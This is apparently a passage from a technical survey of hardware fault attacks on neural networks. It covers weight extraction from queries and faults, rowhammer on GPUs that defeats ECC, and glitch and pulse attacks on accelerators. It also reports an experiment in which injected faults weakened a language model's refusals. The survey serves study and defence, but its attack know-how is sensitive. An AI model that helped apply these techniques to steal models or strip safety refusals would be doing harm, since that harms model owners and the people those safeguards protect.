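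The attack copied a network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, and no weight was off by more than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. The attacker must be able to choose any input and see the raw outputs, and the network must use 64-bit arithmetic. The time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons, which limited the attack to small networks.

Researchers have since removed several of these limits:

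- The method that Liu and colleagues describe in *Navigating the Deep* runs in polynomial time, meaning that the cost no longer explodes with size. They extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons. For 73% of the input space, the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's. The attacker still needs raw outputs and 64-bit arithmetic.
- Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used only the winning class. They copied trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs.
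- Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, recovered the architecture of small convolutional networks as well as the weights. One network took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes.
- Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, extended the approach to smoother activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, extended it to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step.

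These networks are still tiny by current standards, and the methods depend on very small differences in the output. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* that rounding the output to multiples of 2⁻³¹, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, completely stops the original 2020 attack.

### What faults can add to queries

Faults have the clearest advantage on chips that calculate with 8-bit integers. The query attack measures tiny bends, which requires smaller changes to the input than whole steps allow. The safe-error attack was designed for such chips. Faults also help when the attacker cannot choose the inputs freely, because each new fault can produce a new output from an input that would otherwise always give the same one.

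A neuron that is on for practically every input is hard to extract because the attacker doesn't see the bend where it switches. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) showed that a single such neuron can block an attack that uses only the winning class, and that observing a switch becomes exponentially harder with depth. A fault that forces the neuron's output to 0 would switch it off directly. In 2018, Breier and colleagues used a laser to do this to a ReLU in a test program, but not as part of an extraction. Ito and colleagues got around the problem without faults by recovering the missing weights from the next layer.

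Some query attacks already use physical information. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines queries with side-channel measurements. Qaiss and colleagues also describe a 2026 attack that uses electromagnetic emissions to find out whether a ReLU is on. An attacker could learn the same thing with a fault, because if forcing the ReLU's output to 0 changes the prediction, the ReLU was on.

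Finally, faults can reveal details that no query can, such as the common offset in the last layer, but a thief doesn't need them.

### Language models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published attack that recovers the weights of a transformer or language model from its faulty outputs. Research on faults in language models mostly aims to change their behaviour. According to *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025), most studies of bit flips in these models assume that the attacker already knows the exact weights and so has no need to recover them.

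The size of the models is one obstacle. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *FATCAT*, measured about 30 milliseconds for a small language model to process a prompt on an edge GPU. At one fault per prompt and one weight per fault, a model with a billion weights would take about 350 days if every fault hit its target, which is unlikely. *RegionAlign* (2026) reports that undirected electromagnetic faults on a similar device have a near-zero probability of hitting a chosen region of memory. Horvath and colleagues add that the GPU schedules its work differently from run to run, which makes it harder to time a fault in a deep layer.

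The output is another obstacle. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a service often picks one at random according to these probabilities, so two runs can differ without any fault. An attacker who sees only the text would need about 20,000 correct and 20,000 faulty runs, with exactly the same fault each time, to notice that the fault has lowered a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.49. If the service always picks the most likely token, this randomness disappears, but most small changes in probability don't affect the text. A service that reports the probabilities would give the attacker much more information.

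Language models can also keep working after very large faults. In one experiment by Horvath and colleagues, a fault wiped out a whole layer. The model's refusal rate for forbidden requests fell by about half or more, but its answers remained coherent. A cipher that skipped a round would produce an entirely different ciphertext.

The closest published case is *GPUBreach* (2026), in which an attacker who shares a GPU with the victim uses rowhammer to gain access to the victim's GPU memory. The attacker then reads a language model's weights directly, so they don't need to analyze wrong answers.

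## How does this differ from rowhammer?

Rowhammer, the technique behind *GPUBreach*, flips bits in DRAM without writing to them. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a value requires opening the whole row that contains it, and each opening slightly speeds up the leakage in nearby rows. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit changes. *GDDRHammer* puts the number of openings needed at about 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of memory, and as few as 4,800 for the newer LPDDR4. Many newer memory chips refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around this.

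The typical rowhammer attack on a neural network differs from differential fault analysis on five points:

| | Rowhammer on a stored model | Differential fault analysis of inference |
|---|---|---|
| What the fault hits | Weights in DRAM | A value or an instruction in a running computation |
| How long the error lasts | Until the program reloads the model | Usually one run |
| Who can attack | A program on the same machine | Usually someone who holds the device |
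| What the attacker must know | Often the weights, sometimes only the architecture | The architecture and the kind of fault, but not the weights they want |
| What the attacker gains | Wrong predictions | The weights |

A weight flipped by rowhammer stays wrong because the next memory refresh preserves the new value. The attacker can be another customer on a shared cloud machine, and Hu and colleagues explicitly rule out physical access in their attack. An attacker who only wants to do damage does not need to see any predictions.

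### Flipping stored weights

In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers with floating-point weights. Most could lose over 90% of their accuracy from a single bit flip. They estimated that a rowhammer attacker who knew nothing about the model could reduce accuracy by up to 99%.

The Bit-Flip Attack of Rakin and colleagues, also from 2019, showed that carefully chosen flips could ruin even quantised models, whose weights tolerate flips better than unquantised weights do. The attack searches for the bit whose flip most increases the network's error on test data, flips it, and repeats. It needed only 13 flips in simulation.

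These attacks targeted the ordinary main memory of computers. GPUs use other types: GDDR in workstation and gaming cards, and HBM mostly in data centres. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. Tests on four memory banks produced only eight flips, but a single flip could be enough to destroy a network's accuracy. If a flip hits the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight of 0.5, the weight becomes 32,768. Such flips lowered the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points, to almost zero.

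### From one flip to the whole machine

In 2026, three groups used bit flips in GPU memory to take control of the machine. They targeted page tables, the lists that tell the GPU which part of its memory each program may use. A flip in the right entry can give an ordinary program access to its own page table. The program can then rewrite the table and read or change everything in GPU memory, including other users' models.

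Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues found over 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card. Both groups extended their access from the GPU to the computer's main memory. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), this requires the IOMMU to be off, as it is by default in BIOS settings. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. *GPUBreach* gained full control of the computer even with the IOMMU on, by exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver.

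*GPUBreach* also showed that an attacker can ruin a network's accuracy without altering its weights. Changing one instruction in the library that NVIDIA GPUs use for matrix arithmetic reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, with little effect on their speed. A check that looks only for altered weights would not detect this attack.

### What error correction still stops

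Until 2026, owners of these cards could defend themselves simply by switching on ECC. NVIDIA's ECC on these cards appears to add one check byte to every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one wrong bit in such a block and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error, in which case the ECC wrongly flips a fourth bit and reports a successful correction. Owners often leave ECC off because it takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%.

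The earlier attacks produced too few flips for two or three to land in the same block. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found far more. They compared their results, with ECC off, to those of earlier attacks:

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | A6000 | 16 |
| *GeForge* | A6000 | 18 |
| *GPUBreach* | A6000 | 45 |
| *GDDRHammer* | A6000 | 758 |
| *GPUThor* | A4000 | 72,768 |
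| *GPUThor* | A4500 | 75,024 |
| *GPUThor* | A6000 | 114,488 |
| *GPUThor* | A5000 | 377,552 |

The *GDDRHammer* figure corresponds to 94.8 flips per bank, although Hu and colleagues report an average of 129. *GPUThor* produced over a hundred times either number on the A6000. Its highest rate approaches the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that an earlier attack reached on ordinary DDR4 memory.

Even at these rates, ECC would correct almost all the flips. The four A6000 banks had about 57,000 flips with ECC off, but only 53 blocks contained two flips. With ECC on, hammering four banks for about a day each per test pattern caused 94 errors that the ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect.

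An attacker can use both detected and undetected errors. A detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, and the attack caused about one such crash an hour. The GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after the error, during which the attacker's program can use a corrupted page table to take over the computer if the IOMMU is off. The undetected error gave the researchers full control even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips without triggering a crash took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. They could test this only on the A6000, because their cloud provider did not let them enable ECC on the other cards.

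ECC therefore still helps protect a model's weights. It stops the single flips that ruined the classifiers in *GPUHammer*, and silently changing a weight would take at least three flips in the same 16 bytes. But it no longer reliably stops an attacker from taking over the machine and changing the weights that way.

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises NVIDIA's advice as using ECC with the IOMMU and monitoring for memory errors. ECC alone should not count as a complete defence.

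### Which cards are affected

The confirmed cards, the RTX 3060 and the A4000 to A6000, all use GDDR6 memory and belong to NVIDIA's 2020 Ampere generation. *GPUThor* caused no bit flips on the newer Ada cards, on an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X memory, or on an A30 with HBM2. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that earlier tests on cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 also failed.

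A GPU's generation and memory type don't fully predict whether rowhammer will flip its bits. Lin and colleagues write that *GPUThor* worked on every GDDR6 card they tested from one family of Ampere chips, but their appendix lists two cards from that family with no flips, an A10 and a laptop RTX 3080.

Nobody has yet demonstrated rowhammer on a GPU with HBM, the memory in data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100. This may only be because nobody has found the right access pattern. Using special test equipment, researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 after opening a row around 20,000 times.

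### How little the attacker needs to know

The search in the Bit-Flip Attack needs the weights, test data and a weak memory cell under each chosen bit. Later attacks have dropped some of these requirements.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes an attack that needs no data and no search. It reverses the signs of a few of the largest weights in the early layers, so the attacker has to read the weights but never run the network. Two sign flips reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8%, and two flips in the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reduced its score from 78% to 0%. The researchers changed the stored weights directly and name rowhammer and disturbed supply voltages as ways to do this in practice.

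The attack in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (November 2026) requires knowing only the model's architecture, not its weights. It targets the few high-precision numbers in a quantised model, such as its biases. Flipping bit 30 of a 32-bit bias changes a neuron's sum by more than a billion steps, while flipping a bit in an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 16,384. In a convolutional layer, each bias is added to every output of its filter, so one flip can push all of them to the limit of their range.

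The attack can use any high bit of any bias, which makes it much easier to find a usable weak cell. The researchers calculated the odds for a memory in which only one bit in 100 million can flip, assuming that the attacker has searched one gigabyte for weak cells. The chance of finding a cell that fits one particular bit is about 0.3%, while the chance of finding one that fits any of the bits in the target group is at least 94.8% in all six image networks they tested.

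On a real computer with DDR4 memory, a typical attack reduced the accuracy of four language models to 25%, the level expected from guessing, on a multiple-choice test with four options. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96% to 21%. The attack also works while the owner keeps training the model, because training changes the values of the biases but not their positions.

This attacker and the one in differential fault analysis can thus both start out knowing the architecture but not the weights. The damaging attack doesn't reveal the weights, however, because its errors are too large to contain any information about them.

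### Stealing weights with rowhammer

DeepSteal (Rakin et al., 2022) uses rowhammer to copy a network. Whether a weak cell flips depends partly on the bits stored in neighbouring rows. The attacker gets the victim's weights placed next to memory the attacker owns, then checks which of their own bits flip. This reveals some of the weight bits, which the attacker uses to train a copy, as Hector and colleagues later did. On CIFAR-10, copies of some networks were more than 90% accurate.

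An attack's aim therefore doesn't determine which family it belongs to. DeepSteal steals weights, but the errors occur in the attacker's own data, where the weights influence them through the physics of the memory. The victim's network produces no faulty predictions to analyse. Lin and colleagues observed that flips in GPU memory also depend on the stored data, and suggest that this could leak neighbouring values, but they left this to future work.

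### Could rowhammer supply the faults?

The sign reversal that *SNIFF* needs could also come from flipping the sign bit of a stored weight. An attacker who shared a GPU with the victim and could query the network for probabilities might therefore carry out the attack without physical access to the hardware.

A lasting error would even help the attacker, who could measure the same fault with many images and average out the rounding errors. The attacker would not have to undo it before moving on to the next weight, because the formula only needs two networks that differ in one sign. The network with the first sign reversed can serve as the reference for the second. The victim might not notice for a while, since sign flips near the output do little harm. In one image network that Galil and colleagues tested, reversing five of the largest weights in the last ten layers reduced accuracy by less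 than 0.2%, while a single flip in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%.

Rowhammer is hard to use for this because it can only flip weak cells, whose positions are fixed in each memory chip. Even on the A5000, the most vulnerable card in the *GPUThor* tests, only about one bit in 23,000 flipped. The last layer of ResNet-50 in the *SNIFF* example has 20,480 weights, so on average about one of its sign bits would lie on a weak cell. The attacker would have to make the system move the model in memory tens of thousands of times to flip every sign bit. No one appears to have published an attempt.

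Rowhammer also suits the safe-error attack in some ways. A weak cell usually flips in only one direction, so flipping it causes either a bit-set or a bit-reset fault. The fault would last for the whole run, unlike one caused by a laser pulse on a single read. But the attacker would again reach only the weights stored in weak cells.

Rowhammer is a way to cause faults in memory, while differential fault analysis infers secret information from the faulty outputs, whether the faults come from rowhammer or another source such as a laser. In *QuantumHammer* (2020), Mus, Islam and Sunar combined the two. They used rowhammer to flip bits of a secret signing key in memory and worked out the key from the faulty signatures, recovering all of its roughly 11,000 bits without physical access to the machine.

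## Which faults can an attacker cause in real inference hardware?

Researchers have deliberately caused faults in microcontrollers, an Intel edge chip, FPGAs and consumer GPUs while they ran neural networks. Rowhammer can flip only weak cells in DRAM, but a laser, an electromagnetic pulse, or a disturbed clock or supply voltage can also change values during computation. To recover weights, the attacker must hit a chosen value, know how the fault changes it, and be able to repeat the fault. Researchers have come closest to this on microcontrollers. On larger chips, most published faults can ruin predictions but are too imprecise to reveal a weight.

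### Microcontrollers

On a microcontroller, an attacker can target a known operation by timing the fault correctly. The laser attacks described earlier used such timing to set single bits or skip single instructions. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* that these attacks require opening the chip's package and using specialised laboratory instruments. They instead used electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches on a common 32-bit microcontroller running 8-bit image networks.

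The effect of a fault depended on which instruction the pulse hit. When a pulse hit the instruction that loads a pixel, the register received 0. If the processor had skipped the instruction, the register would have kept the previous pixel's value, so the fault must have changed the data. When a pulse hit a multiply-and-add instruction in the second convolutional layer, one byte of the layer's output became 127, the largest value a signed 8-bit activation can have, and the other bytes stayed the same.

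The share of attempts that produced the intended fault varied widely:

| Target | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Copying one pixel of a digit image | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First convolutional layer, digit network | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Second convolutional layer, digit network | 17.8% | 100% |
| One multiply-and-add instruction in the second layer, digit network | 13.0% | Not tested |
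| Second convolutional layer, colour-image network | 5.8% | 100% |

The two methods used different boards, and the processor in the voltage experiments ran at less than a quarter of the other's speed, which may explain part of the gap. The first success on the single instruction came after a median of six attempts.

The attacker needs physical access, a second board of the same type to practise on, and good timing. In the experiments, the program signalled when the target operation began, as in the laser test of the safe-error attack.

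One wrong byte did not reduce an ordinary network's accuracy. Hommes and colleagues therefore poisoned a network's training data or edited its weights in advance, so that an unusual value in that byte made the network predict a class they chose. Every successful fault then produced that class.

The same fault could help recover weights, although they did not try this. It replaces a hidden activation a with 127, which changes each sum that uses the activation by (127 − a) × w, where w is the weight. If a is 0, as many activations are after a ReLU, the fault adds 635 to a sum where the weight is 5. Differential fault analysis needs errors like this, with a known size and location. If the activation feeds the last layer, however, the fault changes all the logits at once, and the attacker again learns only the differences between weights.

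Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical attacks on embedded networks. Fifteen aimed to cause wrong predictions, and two aimed to copy the model. One of those two is the laser attack by Hector and colleagues. The other is a 2026 attack in which Mun and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses against the softmax on an 8-bit microcontroller to extract the weights and biases of the output layer. It appears to be the closest physical counterpart of *SNIFF*, whose faults were simulated. Hommes and colleagues rate the faults in Mun's attack as imprecise, so the method presumably tolerates errors that the attacker doesn't fully control.

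Other faults in the softmax reveal nothing about the weights. Fukuda and colleagues used a clock glitch to end the softmax loop after the first class, so all the other classes had an output of 0 and the device assigned every image to the first class.

Some microcontrollers have sensors that detect glitches. In *BarkBeetle*, an attack on decision trees, the voltage glitches worked on a board whose glitch detection the researchers had turned off.

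### Weights in a memory chip

In their 2026 comparison of number formats, Breier and colleagues aimed pulses at a separate 4-megabyte SRAM chip that held the weights, and ran inference on a GPU that received no pulses. The experiment therefore shows how pulses affect stored weights, but not how they affect a chip during computation.

A single pulse changed between 6% and 7.5% of the bits in the chip, which is at least two million bits. Many of the damaged bytes became 254 or 255, whose bits are all or almost all 1. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, such a byte can fill the exponent with ones and turn the weight into "not a number". About 1.3% of the weights became invalid this way, and the invalid values spread through the network. In the 16-bit format, only about 0.1% of the weights became invalid, but others became enormous. The 8-bit networks were less affected because their weights can't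 take such extreme values.

Pulses at the same position damaged the same addresses on different days and after the researchers switched the chip off and on. This repeatability helps an attacker who wants to ruin a model, but it is of little use for recovering weights because each pulse changes far too many of them at once.

### An edge accelerator

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB stick containing a chip that runs neural networks in small devices. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) opened its casing and exposed the chip package to electromagnetic pulses. In about 16,000 search trials, they found two sensitive spots about 7 millimetres apart. Pulses aimed between these spots mostly made the device hang. The search favoured settings that had already caused faults, so its results do not give unbiased fault rates.

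The researchers measured the rates in another 1,536 trials at one of the two spots. In each trial they fired one pulse and had the stick classify 512 images. They sorted the results into four classes:

- **No effect:** accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal.
- **Small change:** accuracy moved by between 1 and 50 points.
- **Lasting collapse:** accuracy fell by more than 50 points and stayed low until the researchers reloaded the model.
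- **Hang:** the device stopped responding or reported an error, and the researchers had to switch its power off and on.

They tested each combination of network and timing 256 times:

| Network | Pulse | No effect | Small change | Lasting collapse | Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During inference | 57% | Under 1% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | During inference | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
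| VGG-11 | During inference | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | Before inference | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Before inference | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | Before inference | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

Lasting collapse thus occurred in 18% to 31% of trials. Accuracy then fell below 5%, but the software still reported each inference as successful.

The pulses before inference hit a device that had loaded the model but was not yet computing, so they must have damaged something the chip was storing. Such faults are harder to cause elsewhere on the chip. Of 2,750 pulses at random positions on the idle device, only three caused a clear collapse.

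Kučerák and colleagues could not determine whether the pulses had damaged the weights, the compiled instructions or the chip's settings. They recorded the full outputs after 22 collapses. In 12 of them, the network put every image in the same class, with scores at the limit of the number format. In the other 10, the scores stayed in their normal range, but the predictions matched those of the intact network for only about 23% of the images. The favoured class changed from one collapse to the next, even with identical pulse settings.

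The timing was also too coarse to target a specific layer, because ordinary software triggered both the pulse and the inference, which left milliseconds of uncertainty between them. The researchers plan to use a hardware trigger in later work.

A lasting fault would suit an attacker who wants to recover the weights, because they could run many images through the same faulty network. But they can't write an equation for the fault unless they know which number changed and how.

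The results come from a single stick, and the researchers did not run an equally long series of trials without pulses. The rates seem stable, though, since 10 of 64 pulses caused a collapse on each of two days in a smaller test at another position. Reloading the model always restored normal accuracy, which suggests that the pulses did not permanently damage the hardware.

### FPGAs and the clock

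An FPGA accelerator calculates thousands of values at every tick of its clock, and each signal has to pass through its chain of logic gates before the next tick:

clock period ≥ longest signal delay

A timing fault occurs when the chip stores a value before the gates have finished computing it, either because a clock tick comes too early or because a low voltage slows the gates down. Designers leave a margin between the time the gates need and the time the clock allows, so an attacker has to use up that margin to cause a fault.

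In *Derailed*, Ordoñez and Yang attacked AMD's DPU, a ready-made accelerator, by adding a circuit that glitches the clock of the FPGA it runs on. A glitch of two clock ticks near the end of the computation reduced the accuracy of three image networks to between 10% and 20%. The last layer calculates the classes in order, up to 16 at a time, so the timing of the glitch determines which classes it affects. Up to 93% of the images were classified within a chosen range of classes.

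The attackers did not need to know the network's architecture or weights. They moved the glitch through the whole inference to see where accuracy fell most, then examined that stretch more closely. ResNet-50's last layer took only about 37 microseconds of the 8.5-millisecond inference. They could hit it because the accelerator signalled the start of each inference. With the timing uncertainty of the Intel experiment, they would usually have missed it.

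A glitch in the DPU can affect up to 4,096 intermediate results at once, so each faulty score mixes the errors of many weights. Such a glitch can steer a prediction, but it does not give an attacker the single known error that the *SNIFF* formula needs.

In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) aimed a single clock glitch at the argmax step. The glitch made the chip skip one chosen class in the comparison, with a success rate of 80% to 87%. The other classes' scores did not change. Accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. These accuracy figures probably cover only images of the attacked class, since skipping one class should leave most other images unaffected.

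This fault could also help an attacker copy a model, although Malik and colleagues used it only to cause errors. If the chip skips the winning class, it should report the runner-up. An attacker who could skip any number of classes in the same run could learn the full ranking of classes for an image, which is much more informative than the winner alone.

Hommes and colleagues object that attacks of this kind assume access to the hardware design and control over the internal clock. Someone with both can test how an accelerator responds to faults, but an attacker with a finished product usually has neither.

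### Attacks between neighbours on one FPGA

Two cloud customers may one day share an FPGA, each using a separate part of the chip but the same power supply. If one customer's circuit switches many gates at once, it can draw enough current to lower the other's voltage too. Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Neighbors From Hell*, showed that this causes timing faults in simple test circuits, even at clock speeds that the design software rates as safe.

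Boutros's team tested the attack on a real accelerator, which classified 50,000 images with MobileNet, a compact image network, while running next to the attacking circuit. At its safe speed of 540 MHz, the accelerator lost no accuracy. It could run 18% faster than that under attack without losing accuracy, compared with 27% to 31% faster without the attack.

One reason is the safety margin, which averaged 13% of the longest signal delay in the test circuits. The margin may shrink as a chip ages, and the researchers used a new card. Another reason is that networks tolerate many small errors.

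Some errors may have changed the scores without changing any prediction. An attacker who sees the scores could notice these errors but would still not know which of the many multiplications had gone wrong.

Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026), in *PWNN*, used a neural network to attack a cipher. They built a network with single-bit weights and activations, and found pairs of inputs that make unusually many of its gates switch. The circuit passed the manufacturer's design checks because its structure looks like that of any other small network. Processing these inputs made the voltage drop, which caused faults in a neighbouring AES-128 unit.

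Causing more faults did not always produce more usable ones. A usable fault for this attack is a single wrong byte at the right stage. In the best arrangement, five copies of the network produced such a fault in 13.9% of encryptions. Eight copies caused a fault in 99.5% of encryptions, but a usable one in only 1.1%. With five copies, the attacker needed on average 110 plaintexts and 0.57 seconds to collect eight pairs of correct and faulty ciphertexts, enough to calculate the whole key.

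Xu and colleagues could tolerate so many useless faults because the pattern of wrong bytes in a ciphertext shows which faults are usable, whereas a wrong prediction has no such pattern. The two experiments show how much less precision an attacker needs when the output identifies the usable faults. They used different chips, so they do not show that AES is generally easier to disturb.

### Flips outside the weights

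Gongye and Fei, in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, simulated faults in everything an accelerator loads with a model, including instructions and settings. They flipped one bit at a time in the file of a small 8-bit digit-recognition network and ran each version on a real DPU. Between a fifth and a quarter of the roughly 47,000 flips caused a crash, a system lock-up or a serious loss of accuracy.

A bit flip in a scaling factor can reduce the network's accuracy to chance. The chip uses this factor to scale a layer's 32-bit sums back to 8 bits, so one wrong factor distorts all the layer's outputs. This may explain how a single pulse could make accuracy collapse on the Intel stick, although nobody has confirmed that the pulses hit a scaling factor.

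### GPUs

Graphics cards adjust their voltage and clock speed to save power, and their driver lets an administrator change both. In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) used these controls to cause timing faults in three consumer GeForce cards. They assumed an attacker who controls a cloud's hypervisor, the software that manages customers' virtual machines, and who can change the GPU's settings but cannot read a customer's memory.

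Random faults reduced the accuracy of four networks by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The researchers then calculated which activations were most sensitive to errors and injected up to ten faults while the GPU was computing those activations. The accuracy of LeNet-5, a small network that classifies digits, fell from 98.2% to between 19.9% and 30.4%, depending on the GPU. The average loss across all the networks was 64.5 percentage points. In a separate test, 67.9% of the attempts to make LeNet-5 predict a chosen wrong class succeeded.

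The search for sensitive activations requires the network's weights, which the attacker in this scenario can't read. Ordoñez and Yang therefore classify the attack as requiring complete knowledge of the model. Qiu and colleagues could adjust the timing only in steps of a millisecond and couldn't choose which bit flipped. They imitated the cloud with containers on Windows computers.

*Overdrive Fault Attacks on GPUs* (Sabbagh, Fei and Kaeli, 2021) describes the same kind of attack, and Gongye and Fei list GPU overdrive among the ways to inject faults through software alone. It is unclear whether the data-centre cards of 2026 still let software choose such unsafe settings. Owners who overclock their GPUs create a similar risk, because an overclocked GPU makes more errors as it heats up.

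Faults in GPUs remain a concern for manufacturers. Horvath and colleagues, who studied how faults weaken a language model's refusals, notified NVIDIA of the vulnerabilities on 9 October 2026, and the company acknowledged the notice ten days later. But no one appears to have published an attack on a data-centre GPU or a TPU using a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or a voltage or clock glitch. These chips are usually in guarded buildings, so mostly the operator's own staff could attack them this way. In an ordinary cloud, someone with that much access may have easier ways to copy a model.

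### What a missed fault costs

Repeatability is a bigger obstacle than equipment, because an attacker may not notice that a fault has missed its target. Kučerák and colleagues describe the electromagnetic pulse tool as low-cost, and they positioned it with 3D-printed parts.

In the safe-error attack, a missed fault looks the same as a bit that was already 1. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all miss is

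(1 − p)^k

At the 13% success rate of electromagnetic pulses on a single instruction, an attacker would need 34 attempts at a fault to bring the chance that they all fail below 1%. Some of these repeats would be unnecessary, because several inputs can expose the same bit. But the attack already takes millions of faults, so even a few repeats of each would add millions more. The laser faults in Hector and colleagues' experiment were perfectly repeatable, so this problem did not arise.

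A failed fault is easier to spot with the *SNIFF* formula. It leaves the output probability unchanged, so the formula gives a weight of 0. Such weights are rare in a trained layer, so the attacker can tell that the fault probably failed and try again. At a success rate of 13%, the 20,490 faults for the last layer of ResNet-50 would take about 158,000 attempts. Voltage glitches with a success rate near 100% would need very few repeats, but nobody has shown that they can reverse the sign of a single product.

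The table shows which faults researchers have caused in each type of device. "Simulated" means that they changed the values in software.

| Device | Fault | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | One chosen weight bit set to 1 while the chip reads it | Demonstrated with a laser |
| Microcontroller | One skipped instruction | Demonstrated with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and clock glitches |
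| Microcontroller | One activation byte set to a known value | Demonstrated with electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches |
| Microcontroller | Sign of one chosen product reversed, as in *SNIFF* | Simulated |
| Separate memory chip | Millions of wrong weight bits at once | Demonstrated, with inference on another device |
| Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 | Lasting damage to the loaded model, in an unknown place | Demonstrated on one stick |
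| Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 | Fault in a chosen layer or weight | Not shown |
| FPGA | Wrong scores for a chosen group of classes | Demonstrated with a clock glitch |
| FPGA | One chosen class skipped in the final comparison | Demonstrated with a clock glitch |
| FPGA | One chosen instruction changed from AND to XOR | Demonstrated with a laser |
| FPGA | One flipped bit anywhere in the model file | Simulated, then run on a real accelerator |
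| Shared FPGA | Accuracy loss caused by a neighbour at the safe clock speed | Not shown; one attempt failed |
| Consumer GPU | Timing faults at roughly chosen moments | Demonstrated through voltage and frequency control |
| Consumer GPU | One chosen bit of an activation flipped by a timing fault | Simulated |
| Data-centre GPU or TPU | Any fault from a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or a glitch | Not shown |

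## Do accelerators fail one bit at a time?

Accelerators usually don't fail one bit at a time. Most simulations of hardware faults flip one random bit in a weight or an activation, but recent studies of GPUs and TPUs found that one defect or particle strike often corrupts several bits or a whole block of results. These studies examined chips that failed without an attacker, or simulated such failures. Their findings matter for fault analysis because it depends on a realistic fault model.

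Silent data corruption is a wrong result that the hardware does not report. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's estimate that it happened every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models on thousands of chips.

### What a defective GPU gets wrong

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU using a gate-level model, which reproduces the chip's individual logic gates. For each defect, they fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1. They ran 63 small test programs, such as additions and matrix multiplications, and compared the results with those of an intact chip. About 25,000 combinations of program and defect gave wrong results with no error reported, and about 28,000 made the GPU hang or report an error.

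The silent cases contained 600 million wrong values:

| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| All bits 0 | 50.68% |
| Other changed bits | 48.31% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.01% |

The shares are fractions of the wrong values, not of the defects, so a defect that corrupts many values has more weight. A defect in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks, and the wrong values were mostly zeros. Many of these zeros probably appeared because the GPU never wrote a result to the output memory, which contained zeros at the start.

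In the second group, one-bit changes made up less than 40% of the wrong values whichever part of the chip was defective, compared with 72% to 98% in earlier reports on ordinary processors. The lowest bits changed most often and the exponent bits least often. A simulation that picks bits of a 32-bit number uniformly at random hits the exponent a quarter of the time, so it produces too many huge errors.

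The wrong values also formed regular patterns. This GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together, and a defect affects only the threads that use the broken part. If those are threads 5 and 21 of every group, for example, every 16th result is wrong, starting with result 5. Tung and colleagues found intervals of 2, 4, 8 and 16, depending on the defective part and the number format.

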